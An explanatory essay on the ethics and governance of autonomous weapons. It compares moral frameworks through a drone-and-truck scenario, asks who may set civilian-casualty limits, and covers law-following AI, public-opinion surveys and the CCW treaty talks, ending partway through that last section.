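A consequentialist judges an action by its results and gives everyone's interests equal weight. If the drone fires, it kills ten people. Suppose the shells, if they get through, have a 50 percent chance of killing 30 invading soldiers. Firing then saves an expected 15 lives, more than the ten it takes, so the drone should fire. But if losing the shells also makes the village fall, and the occupation then kills 20 people, firing leads to 30 deaths and the drone should hold fire.

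The calculation is easy, but nobody has the numbers for it, because they depend on how the rest of the war would go with and without one truck. A machine could run more simulations than a general, but its results would still depend on guesses about what an occupying army will do next year.

A sensible option for consequentialists is to choose good rules and then follow them. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian whom McMahan quotes, thought a moral soldier should try to force the enemy to submit, but without doing harm that is great compared with what it contributes to that end. He also thought the rules for soldiers should ignore whether the war is just. A consequentialist could therefore give the drone much the same rules as Walzer would, but would have to abandon them if other rules turned out to save more people.

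### Killing by machine

Unlike the views so far, the dignity objection is to the drone itself. In the ICRC's version, it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are, and handing the decision to a machine undermines the dignity of the soldiers it targets and the civilians it endangers. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that better technology, however accurate, doesn't answer this objection, because it is about who makes the decision.

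The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave an early argument of this kind. In his view, a war can be waged justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths. The programmer, the commander and the machine are all not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, so nobody is. Using such a weapon therefore treats the enemy "like vermin".

This excuses the commander too easily. Leveringhaus argues that anyone who launches a weapon knowing it may behave unpredictably is responsible for taking that risk. States can also accept responsibility for acts they did not order. The United States, for example, compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot civilians.

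Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to find a better foundation for the same unease. They accept Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides may attack one another, and ask what makes this permissible. Their argument goes like this:

1. Soldiers have a right that nobody target them, but by enlisting they give it up to enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return.
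2. You can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, because the other party has to know when not to use the permission.
3. Having duties requires understanding the value of human life. People get this from having plans of their own and knowing that they will die.
4. A machine has no such understanding, even if it follows every rule perfectly.
5. So soldiers have not given machines permission to target them, and an enemy officer cannot pass on his own permission.

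For the last step, they compare the officer to an accountant. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not given him permission to send them to another firm.

On this view the drone should hold fire, whoever owns it. If it fired, it would wrong the conscripts and the six civilians. Skerker and colleagues think that civilians accept the risk of proportionate attacks only from people who can appreciate what they are doing. A pilot who fired the same missile by remote control and killed the same ten people might wrong none of them.

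The argument is hard to apply to this truck, though, because its model covers only volunteers who serve "basically just" states. The guards never enlisted, and the invader may not be basically just. Skerker and colleagues leave conscripts to a separate argument that they don't give.

Skerker and colleagues also raise a more general dilemma for their own argument. If the weapon is simple, it is just a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to obey the laws of war, it may be a moral agent after all, and soldiers can give up their rights to it. They accept the first half. They reply to the second that a machine without any moral understanding could follow the rules better than people do by making fewer mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun or reacting too late.

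That seems right, but it shows only that a very capable weapon need not be a moral agent, not that the officer who launches it has handed over the decision to kill. If the machine has no mind, it is natural to say that the officer killed the guards with a complicated tool. So the objection is strongest when the officer has little idea whom the weapon will attack, and weak when he sends it after a particular truck.

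People who accept the dignity objection must also decide what to forbid. The drone's target is a truck, so a ban on targeting people would let it fire and kill all ten people as a side effect. The ICRC suggests that the danger to people may also justify limits on weapons that attack objects. Under a rule against firing whenever people are in danger, the drone would only need to detect whether anyone was close to the truck. A heat camera could detect the guards, and if it couldn't detect people inside the houses, the drone could treat the houses as occupied. This is the only view here for which a machine could gather most of the facts needed.

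### A pope and a government

Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion from Catholic teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) published on May 25, 2026. He wrote that lethal decisions must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). He also wrote, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable" (quoted in Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto*).

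Leo also called just war theory "outdated" because people have used it to justify any kind of war. This is a big break with Catholic tradition, since the theory owes much to Augustine and Aquinas. But he kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", according to *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026), from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB). Catholics may disagree about how much of the theory remains. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just* takes the encyclical to mean that just war theory needs re-examining, and counts legitimate self-defence as part of the theory.

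The encyclical gives two reasons not to fire on the truck. The invaders are not defending themselves, and an automated process would be making the decision. If the drone belonged to the defenders, only the second reason would remain, and it would no longer apply if a responsible person made the decision. That person would still have to judge whether killing six civilians was acceptable, which a right to self-defence does not settle.

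China's government has taken a much narrower position. Taddeo and Blanchard quote its 2018 statement, which defines lethal autonomous weapons as having at least five features. The weapons are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that attacks only certain trucks doesn't kill regardless of its target, so it falls outside this definition. The statement is a diplomatic definition, not a theory of ethics, and it provides no way to weigh the six civilians.

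### Character instead of rules

Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do. The philosopher Don Howard applies this to weapons in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay from Dakota Digital Academy. He wants to supplement Arkin's rules with moral habits that machines learn from examples, much as children do, because nobody can write a rule for every situation.

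Arkin objects that nobody could reliably predict what such a machine would do, or reconstruct its reasons afterwards. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and often make up their reasons after the fact. That is true, but an army can question one bad officer and remove him. If it copies one badly trained model into a thousand drones, they will all make the same mistake.

A humane officer who found the truck would look for some way to spare the civilians and the frightened guards, and would probably wait. It is less clear what the officer would do if waiting meant the shells got through. Compassion is a virtue, but so is loyalty to one's comrades. The machine would need good examples of how to balance the two, and here the invading army's officers would supply them.

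Reversing the sides makes a difference under some of these frameworks and not others.

| Framework | The drone is the invader's | The drone is the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Fire if six deaths are not excessive and no feasible precaution would spare them | The same |
| Walzer | Fire on those terms, after taking due care | The same |
| McMahan | Hold fire | Fire if proportionate, after trying to spare the conscripts |
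| Consequentialism, case by case | Depends on the later course of the war | Depends on the later course of the war |
| Skerker and colleagues | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Hold fire | Hold fire unless a responsible person decides |
| Virtue ethics | Try to spare people, probably by waiting | The same, though a just cause may matter to a good officer |

### Is the law the only workable standard?

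One appealing response to this much disagreement is to program the weapon to follow the law instead of a moral theory. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. Enemies need a common standard, so its rules must be acceptable to governments with very different moral beliefs.
2. A rule that depends on who has the just cause will restrain nobody, because almost everyone who fights believes that their own cause is just.
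3. A rule for combat must rely on facts that are available in combat.
4. The law of armed conflict meets these conditions and no rival does.

Therefore, autonomous weapons should follow the law of armed conflict and nothing else.

The first premise is plausible. States can punish people for breaking the law of armed conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many liberals think coercive rules should rest on reasons that others can accept. The law is widely accepted. Howard counts 174 states that have ratified Additional Protocol I, and argues that weapon designers can rely on this consensus even though people disagree about morality in general.

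The second premise is the strongest. Dill and Shue observe in *Limiting the Killing in War* that Walzer and McMahan both explain the rules of war by the rights that individuals keep or lose. The encyclopedia attributes a different defence to Dill and Shue, among others, which justifies the rules by their long-run effects. If the law required unjust soldiers to lay down their arms, they would ignore it, and if it gave just soldiers extra permission to harm civilians, both sides would use that permission.

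Even McMahan agrees that the law should treat both sides alike. He distinguishes the "deep morality" of war from its laws, which should be whatever rules work best. No country could give a fair trial to every soldier in an invading army. The winners would always find that their own war had been just. And soldiers who expected a trial for fighting would be less willing to surrender.

Walzer objects to this split between useful rules and the deeper morality. He thinks soldiers won't accept limits merely because they are useful; the rules must also seem right to them. This is a reasonable worry about people, but it hardly applies to a drone, which will follow a rule whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Autonomous weapons therefore make it easier to keep a useful rule that doesn't match the deeper morality.

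The law itself only partly satisfies the third premise. The encyclopedia calls weighing lives in war "informationally incredibly demanding" and says that soldiers need a principle they can apply. The ban on targeting civilians is such a principle, but proportionality is not, since the drone has no information about where the shells are going. A rule against firing when people are nearby would require fewer facts, but it fails the first premise because the major military powers have shown no sign of accepting it. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true, since the law is more widely accepted than its rivals but not easier to use.

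The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. An instruction to follow the law does not settle whether six deaths are excessive, and owners who set different casualty limits could all sincerely claim to be following it. The encyclopedia calls the legal test unintelligible as a basic moral principle, but suggests that people with different moral views may be able to accept the test for that reason.

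The law also doesn't settle how much weight an attacker should give civilians' lives if the defenders parked the truck in the village to shelter it behind them. Some philosophers think the attacker may give those lives less weight, because the defenders put them in danger and because this discourages others from doing the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, arguing that the civilians did nothing to lose their protection and that killing them to discourage others would be using them as a means. The programmer therefore has to decide whether the weapon should count six such civilians as six or as three.

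The law applies equally whether or not a war is just, so a drone could comply with it fully while killing an innocent country's soldiers to help conquer that country. McMahan argues that the law should stay neutral, but that individual conscience should be guided by deep morality, which requires people to refuse to fight unless they are confident that their war is just.

This division of labour needs people who can refuse. A drone can't, so an army that replaces soldiers with drones has fewer people who might object on grounds of conscience. Taddeo and Blanchard report the related fear that governments could wage war without having to overcome the objections of their own soldiers or citizens. The people who can still refuse are those who build, supply, program and launch the weapons, and there may be far fewer of them than soldiers in an invading army.

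The law of war is the best available minimum for a weapon's values, but it can't be all of them. Somebody must still decide how much further the weapon should go to spare civilians, and somebody outside the weapon must judge whether the war is justified.

### The moral case for autonomous weapons

Some philosophers think all this misses the main point, which is that human soldiers behave badly and die. Howard, who shares Arkin's hope that machines could do better, cites the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He says a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself, because its orders would have listed the site as protected. He is probably right, if someone had entered the hospital's coordinates correctly.

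Erich Riesen makes a fuller case in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He begins with the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, which Bradley Strawser used to defend remotely piloted drones. Riesen extends this to psychological harm and to moral risk, meaning the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as reliably as a remotely piloted drone, a state should use the autonomous weapon, because fewer people have to decide to kill.

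Riesen's most original argument is about guilt. He imagines that either one commander or a panel of eleven people must decide on a drone strike that will also kill three civilians. He prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because he thinks the badness of being guilty grows faster than the amount of guilt. If it grows with the square of the amount, the badness is 100 for one person with 10 units of guilt, but only 10 in total for ten people with 1 unit each. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the guilt for mistakes among designers, companies and officials.

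This may help the people who bear the guilt, but it doesn't help the people killed, and it could lead to more deaths. Riesen admits that a pilot who feels less responsible may kill more carelessly, but says that this can't happen to a machine. It can still happen to the people who set the machine's limits. An official who is one of fifty people responsible for a limit of 20 may think about it less carefully than a pilot who has to watch the strike.

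His second argument is better. A drone loses nothing that matters morally if destroyed, so it can wait, fly closer to check, or use a weapon that doesn't kill. Riesen mentions the engineer John Canning, who hopes to build a machine that targets weapons instead of the people holding them. In the village, such a drone might disable the truck's engine and leave the shells and the ten people intact. Riesen concedes that remotely piloted drones have this advantage too, but an autonomous one would keep it when the enemy jams the link.

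The dignity objection competes with this argument but doesn't refute it. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, a ban would protect some people's dignity, but other people would die as a result. Skerker and colleagues take no position on which should take priority. It would be hard to explain to the families in the village that a machine less likely to kill civilians was available but wasn't used because it would have been disrespectful. That is a reason to find out whether the machines really would kill fewer civilians, which Riesen himself says is an open question. He argues only that we shouldn't ban them now and should continue to develop them.

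Leveringhaus is less hopeful. He thinks that current machines can identify a tank but can't reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, and that the real moral problem is that they are unpredictable. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing where, when or what it will attack puts everyone in the area at risk.

Strawser's principle applies to just military actions, and Riesen recommends autonomous weapons for just wars, but the invaders in the village are not fighting one. Their drone may spare their own soldiers from death, trauma and guilt, but on McMahan's view those soldiers should not be there at all. The better the drone protects them, the easier it becomes to invade. Riesen answers that any technology that makes war safer has this effect, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse in this respect. But he has not shown that they are no worse, and an invader can buy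 the same drone as a defender.

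## Who has the right to decide

Suppose the invading country held a referendum on its drones, and the voters chose a limit of ten civilian deaths per attack. The drone over the village would then fire on the truck, because its estimate of six civilian deaths is below the limit. Even if ten is the right limit, the villagers could still ask what gives another country's voters the right to set it.

Whether a principle is right is a separate question from who may impose it on people who disagree. A person or body with the right to decide has legitimate authority, even if it decides badly. A foreign general might choose a more humane limit on autonomous weapons than a country's parliament would, and still have no right to choose it.

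*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI in general, between whether a system has the right objectives and what gives someone the right to set them. It treats legitimacy as sociological, depending on whether the governed public accepts the power over it as justified. This works badly for weapons, because a war of conquest can be very popular at home and the people being conquered are not part of the public whose acceptance counts. An owner of autonomous weapons therefore needs an argument for its right to decide that rests on more than approval at home.

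### Principles that opponents could share

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) looks for principles for AI that people with different moralities could accept. He writes about AI in general, but his argument applies well to autonomous weapons.

1. Reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and evidence and argument won't bring them all to the same view.
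2. So even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it.
3. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination.
4. We should therefore look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements.

Rules for autonomous weapons could come from an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same rules for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce harm. The ban on targeting civilians has similarly broad support. But people who agree on a rule's wording can disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found agreement on ideas such as fairness and responsibility, but wide differences in how people interpreted them. People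 can likewise agree that "excessive" civilian harm is wrong but disagree about how much is excessive. The review also found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate, although armed drones have been used in several African wars.

Gabriel also uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. He expects them to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to keep opportunities for human control. Someone who might turn out to be a villager, a conscript or a citizen of the invading country would hardly agree that foreigners' lives count for less. But the veil doesn't determine whether the limit should be 5 or 20, because a lower limit might also prolong a just war.

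The remaining option is to vote. Gabriel thinks voting can make principles binding in a way that good arguments can't, because people have actually endorsed the result. But majorities can be inconsistent, as could happen if three equal groups had to choose between a ban on autonomous attacks, a limit of 5 and a limit of 20.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
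| Pacifists | Ban | 5 | 20 |
| Moderates | 5 | 20 | Ban |
| Generals, who would rather have no weapon than a feeble one | 20 | Ban | 5 |

Two of the three groups prefer the ban to a limit of 5, two prefer 5 to 20, and two prefer 20 to the ban. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another one. If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that somebody has to decide how to weigh and compare preferences, so adding up preferences instead of votes still gives someone power over the result.

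In a later reply, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) think that the best argument for letting the affected people choose an AI's values, instead of moral experts, is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. The argument depends on four premises: that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it. They doubt all four. If an AI assistant refuses to buy you meat, you can buy it yourself or use another assistant, so nobody has coerced you. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by ensuring that people always have several AIs to choose from.

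This reply works for assistants but not for weapons, because nobody in the village can switch to a drone with different values. The drone can also kill them, which is worse than coercion.

Their doubts about democracy are more troublesome. Any vote needs rules, and those rules need a justification too. For weapons, the rule about who may vote is the hardest to justify. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argue that the operation of an AI system needs a justification that extends to the people it affects. If they are right, a process that leaves out the villagers fails, however fairly it treats everyone else.

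### The state that owns the weapon

The elected government and its commanders have the most obvious claim.

1. Somebody must set the limits, and whoever does so should answer for the results.
2. Voters can remove the government, and the government can dismiss or prosecute its commanders.
3. Governments and commanders know things about the war that others don't, such as where the shells are going.
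4. Therefore, the government should set the limits and its commanders should apply them.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An unelected government can't rely on the second. The third supports letting commanders apply a limit but not letting them choose it, just as a surgeon who knows far more than the patient still needs the patient's consent.

The biggest difficulty is with the second premise. The government that sets the threshold answers to its own voters, and foreign civilians can't vote there. Worse, the voters' interests often conflict with the civilians', because the voters' soldiers may die if the drone holds fire and foreigners die if it fires. A politician who lowers the limit from 20 to 5 may therefore lose votes at home and can't gain any in the village. Elections normally protect people by letting them punish leaders who harm them, but the people most at risk here don't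 have this protection.

Some voters do care about foreigners, but they can act only on what they know. Israel's military raised its limit to 20 by an internal order in October 2023, and a newspaper investigation described the order in detail the following year. Gabriel also denies that ruling a territory is enough to give anyone the right to decide what AI does there, and the invader doesn't yet rule the village.

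A legislature can argue that it should decide because rules about killing should be general, people should make them before they know which attack they will want to justify, and a body that debates in public and includes the opposition is best placed to do this. The point about timing is strong, because a commander who wants to destroy a particular truck tonight is a poor judge of whether six deaths are too many.

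If public debate sets a weapon's limits, the enemy can learn and exploit them. Defenders who know that a drone will not kill more than five civilians can park each truck beside six. A legislature is also slow and far from the attack. The ICRC says the intent of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the consequences of the particular attack; it is not enough that people developed, deployed and activated the weapon. A member of parliament who voted on the limits two years earlier has no such connection.

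Despite these objections, the legislature can still ban attacks on people altogether, decide which officials may set a numerical limit, keep that limit secret but show it to a committee, and require a report whenever it changes. But its members answer to the same voters as the government does.

### The company that builds it

A developer can argue from a right that nearly everyone has.

1. People may refuse to help with what they believe to be wrong, and they keep this right when they form a company.
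2. The developer knows better than its customers what its model can't do reliably.
3. Therefore, it may forbid uses that it thinks are wrong or unsafe.

The first premise is correct, but it supports only a right to refuse, not a right to govern. If one company makes the only good model, its refusal can determine how a whole country fights, and nobody elected its executives. They also answer to investors, who may want the limits removed. Developers know their models well enough to warn, for example, that one confuses ambulances with troop carriers, but this doesn't make them experts on whether a war is just.

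Steingrüber and Baum point out that a developer's refusal doesn't coerce the state if the state can buy a similar model elsewhere. The developer's claim is therefore strongest when it has many competitors, but its refusal then protects the villagers least. When it has no competitors, the refusal works, but looks more like one company governing the army. The US government's dispute with Anthropic over such limits has reached the courts.

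### The people outside the state

One argument for letting the international community decide is that a rule for both sides should come from a body that neither side controls. Almost everyone is a citizen of some state, so an agreement among all states would represent the villagers as well as the invaders. States have agreed on rules for weapons before, so such an agreement may be possible.

But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so those with the most drones can stay out. The premise about representation is also weak. A government may not speak for a village it has persecuted for years, and if each state has one vote, a small island has as much say as India. Gabriel raises this problem when he asks whether a global vote on AI should represent individuals or states.

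That leaves the people whom the weapon may kill.

1. The more a decision threatens people's lives, the stronger their claim to a say in it.
2. The limit threatens the villagers' lives more than anyone else's, and they did nothing to bring the drone there.
3. Therefore, they have the strongest claim to a say in the limit.

The obvious objection is that they would say no, and so would the four guards, who also have a claim under the first premise. If everyone at risk had a veto, a defender could never attack an invader's truck, and the invader would win. Holding a vote among the enemy during a war would also be impossible.

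This rules out giving the villagers a veto, but they still have a claim to be considered. Theories of legitimacy usually explain why citizens should obey their rulers, but the drone's owner is asking the villagers to accept a risk of death, not to obey. It should have to give them a reason that does not depend on their being foreign.

One test is whether the government would use the same limit if the six civilians were its own citizens. Suppose the enemy truck has stopped in a village on the government's side of the border, with the same shells and the same number of people nearby. If the limit is 20 abroad and 0 at home, military necessity doesn't explain the difference. A government does have special duties to its own citizens, and these may justify spending more to protect them, but it is much harder to see how they could justify killing more foreigners.

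None of these claims supports sole authority, so it makes sense to divide the right to decide. The division could let several bodies lower the limit while none could raise it alone. In symbols:

limit in the weapon = min(legislature's limit, government's limit, commander's limit)

If the legislature allows a drone to endanger up to 10 foreign civilians, the government 5 and the commander 3, the drone's limit is 3. A treaty or a supplier's contract could add further limits. The foreign civilians still have no vote, but anyone who wants to endanger more of them needs the agreement of several bodies instead of one. However, one timid or hostile body could stop a country from defending itself, so there must be an agreed procedure for raising a limit.

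### Answering to the law

All these arrangements assume that the weapon obeys whoever sets its limits. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people who command them only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. The paper defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, so a small recognition model in a drone would not count. But the idea could apply to a weapon that carries a capable language model or takes orders from one.

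In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry mainly about a government staffed by "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principals without regard to the law. A president who wants to do something illegal now needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse. Replacing them with obedient software removes this check. Punishment afterwards may not make up for this, because legal immunity often protects governments and their staff. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want proof that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before a government hands them power.

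Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into code, as Arkin did with his governor. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can read laws directly, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They argue that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. That claim is plausible in a democracy, where people make the law through a public procedure and can change it.

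The proposal would place legal duties on the AI itself. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the proposal's central innovation as giving an AI legal duties without a legal person's full rights. For weapons, this seems to conflict with the ICRC's view that people cannot transfer their obligations to machines, but the two are compatible if the machine's duty is added to the commander's and does not replace it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their proposal as a complement to holding people liable, though a commander on trial would be tempted to argue that the drone had checked the law.

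It matters whose law the weapon follows, because the invader's law may make the attack on the truck a duty while the defender's law makes it murder. If the drone follows its owner's law, the owner's parliament can legalise the attack by statute, and a dictator can do it by decree. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law. These would best protect citizens whose own government used drones against them, for instance to attack protesters. They would protect villagers abroad much less, since American courts have generally held that foreigners outside the United States can't claim constitutional rights. The villagers need the law of armed conflict, which their own state may have helped to make.

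Someone must also interpret that law in the field. An order to attack a marked ambulance carrying wounded soldiers is plainly illegal, and a law-following drone should refuse it. Deciding whether killing six people to destroy the truck is excessive requires interpretation, and there are three obvious candidates for who should decide.

- The government's lawyers could do so in advance. If they tell the drone that "excessive" means more than 20, the government has regained the power that the proposal was meant to limit.
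- The model could work it out for itself. Its answer would then depend on its training, so the developer would have much of the power.
- A court could decide, but normally only after the attack, and perhaps never.

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a lawyer during the attack. The proposal therefore works best as a check on plainly illegal orders, such as the one involving the ambulance. This is valuable because those are the orders a tyrant most needs someone to obey. The proposal does little to settle who may choose the number.

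### The public conscience

The Martens Clause appeals to "the dictates of public conscience", which seems to give everyone a say. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at The Hague, proposed it during a dispute about civilians who resist an occupying army. Smaller countries expected to be occupied, so they wanted more protection for these civilians than the great powers would accept.

Human Rights Watch cited the clause when it called for a treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons. The argument from the clause goes like this:

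1. New weapons must not violate the dictates of the public conscience, even if no treaty mentions them.
2. The public conscience condemns machines that decide to kill people.
3. Therefore, such machines are already unlawful.

The first premise holds only if the clause is legally binding, which is disputed. One way to test the second is to count opinions, but a conscience is more than an opinion. In wartime, frightened or angry people often support things they are later ashamed of. A public conscience presumably consists of moral judgments that people keep when they know the facts and have thought about them, and "public" can hardly mean the public of one country. Surveys can still be evidence of it if people give stable answers for moral reasons.

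The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013. She describes the survey in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. About 55 percent of Americans opposed the weapons, as did a majority of military personnel. According to Good Authority, members of the military, veterans and their families were more opposed than civilians. Later Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch found that about 61 percent of respondents across many countries opposed the weapons. In 2020, 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line."

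Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, thinks much of this opposition depends on context. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment, apparently his, in which 41 percent of respondents supported autonomous weapons when the question presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61 percent when the question presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers.

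Carpenter complained that Horowitz's questions were biased in favour of killer robots and a poor measure of conscience. Horowitz denied the bias and replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a question about autonomous weapons without context mixes up people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, and that many people can't easily put moral attitudes into words. Both have a point, because people given no context have to imagine one, perhaps from a film, but any context the question provides may lead them to an answer.

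### Whom the surveys ask

In the largest experiment on machine ethics, the Moral Machine experiment (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

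The experiment is good evidence that cultures differ about whom a machine should save, but it doesn't show what limit people would build into a drone. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, and they were judging car crashes, which involve no enemy, no military advantage and no side with a just cause. Gabriel would add that even a perfect survey shows only what people believe, and they could be wrong.

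For weapons, differences within countries seem to matter more than differences between them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. It asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support. A government that claims to speak for its nation's values on military AI is therefore probably representing only one side of a domestic disagreement.

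The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, though its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated this system lower (standardised effect −0.17), but a belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor, and raised ratings (0.74). Calling the weapon a "defence system" may also have raised its ratings, because that sounds better than a drone hunting for people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more objections on principle.

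*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf, provides the best evidence on why people object. In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers varied the risk they described of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

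With no information about the risk, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. When people read that the two drones were equally likely to make this mistake, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled. When they read that it was slightly less likely to do so, the odds rose another tenfold. Odds are the share who prefer something divided by the share who don't, so the percentages work out roughly as follows:

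- **No information:** 0.07 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.075, which is 7 percent.
- **Equal risk:** 0.075 × 2.01 ≈ 0.15, or about 13 percent.
- **Autonomous drone slightly safer:** 0.15 × 10.24 ≈ 1.5, or about 60 percent.

Slightly changing one fact turned a tiny minority into a majority. A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain why. Without being told the risks, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its targets about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one about 37 percent. Much of the opposition therefore seems to rest on a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate, which better technology could make false.

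Some opposition remained. Making the autonomous drone much safer instead of slightly safer did not significantly increase support, and roughly a third of people still preferred the human pilot. Horowitz has since come to a similar view. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) finds that moral conviction is common but that some opposition depends on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference in the Nigerian scenario, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity mattered. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a ban on the public conscience, because responsibility and dignity are the arguments that would still apply if the weapons became more accurate.

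The effect of accuracy isn't limited to Americans. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, although support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

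Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions shifted when the question said that another country was developing them. That shift may be a sensible response to a threat, but it would be odd if a weapon stopped violating the public conscience because an enemy had started to build it.

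So surveys can show that people dislike autonomous killing and that many would accept it if it spared civilians, but they don't reveal a settled verdict that could serve as law. They also mostly poll the wrong people because, like elections, they include those who might own the weapon but not those it might kill. Smetana and colleagues asked Americans about a strike on a Nigerian village, and the nine countries Jungherr and colleagues surveyed did not include Ukraine or any other active war zone.

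*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute that asked people to imagine both using these weapons and facing them. If their own country went to war, 71 percent wanted it to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones. If they were under attack, 60 percent would rather face remotely operated weapons. Few of the respondents probably had any reason to expect an attack, though.

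## International rules on autonomous weapons

If every state accepted the same rules for autonomous weapons, neither the invader nor the villagers' government could complain that the other had imposed its ethics. Diplomats have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a text, but it leaves most of the hard moral choices to each state. In November they extended the drafting by two years without deciding whether the result will be binding.

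### A convention with 128 vetoes

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention is mostly procedural. The limits are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people, and a state can join some protocols and not others. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably become a new protocol.

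The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. There are 128 parties, and each has a veto. They need consensus to open negotiations as well as to adopt a final text, so one government can stop a treaty before anyone has drafted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (The parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

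No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Resolution 78/241, from the year before, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reproduces the report that followed.

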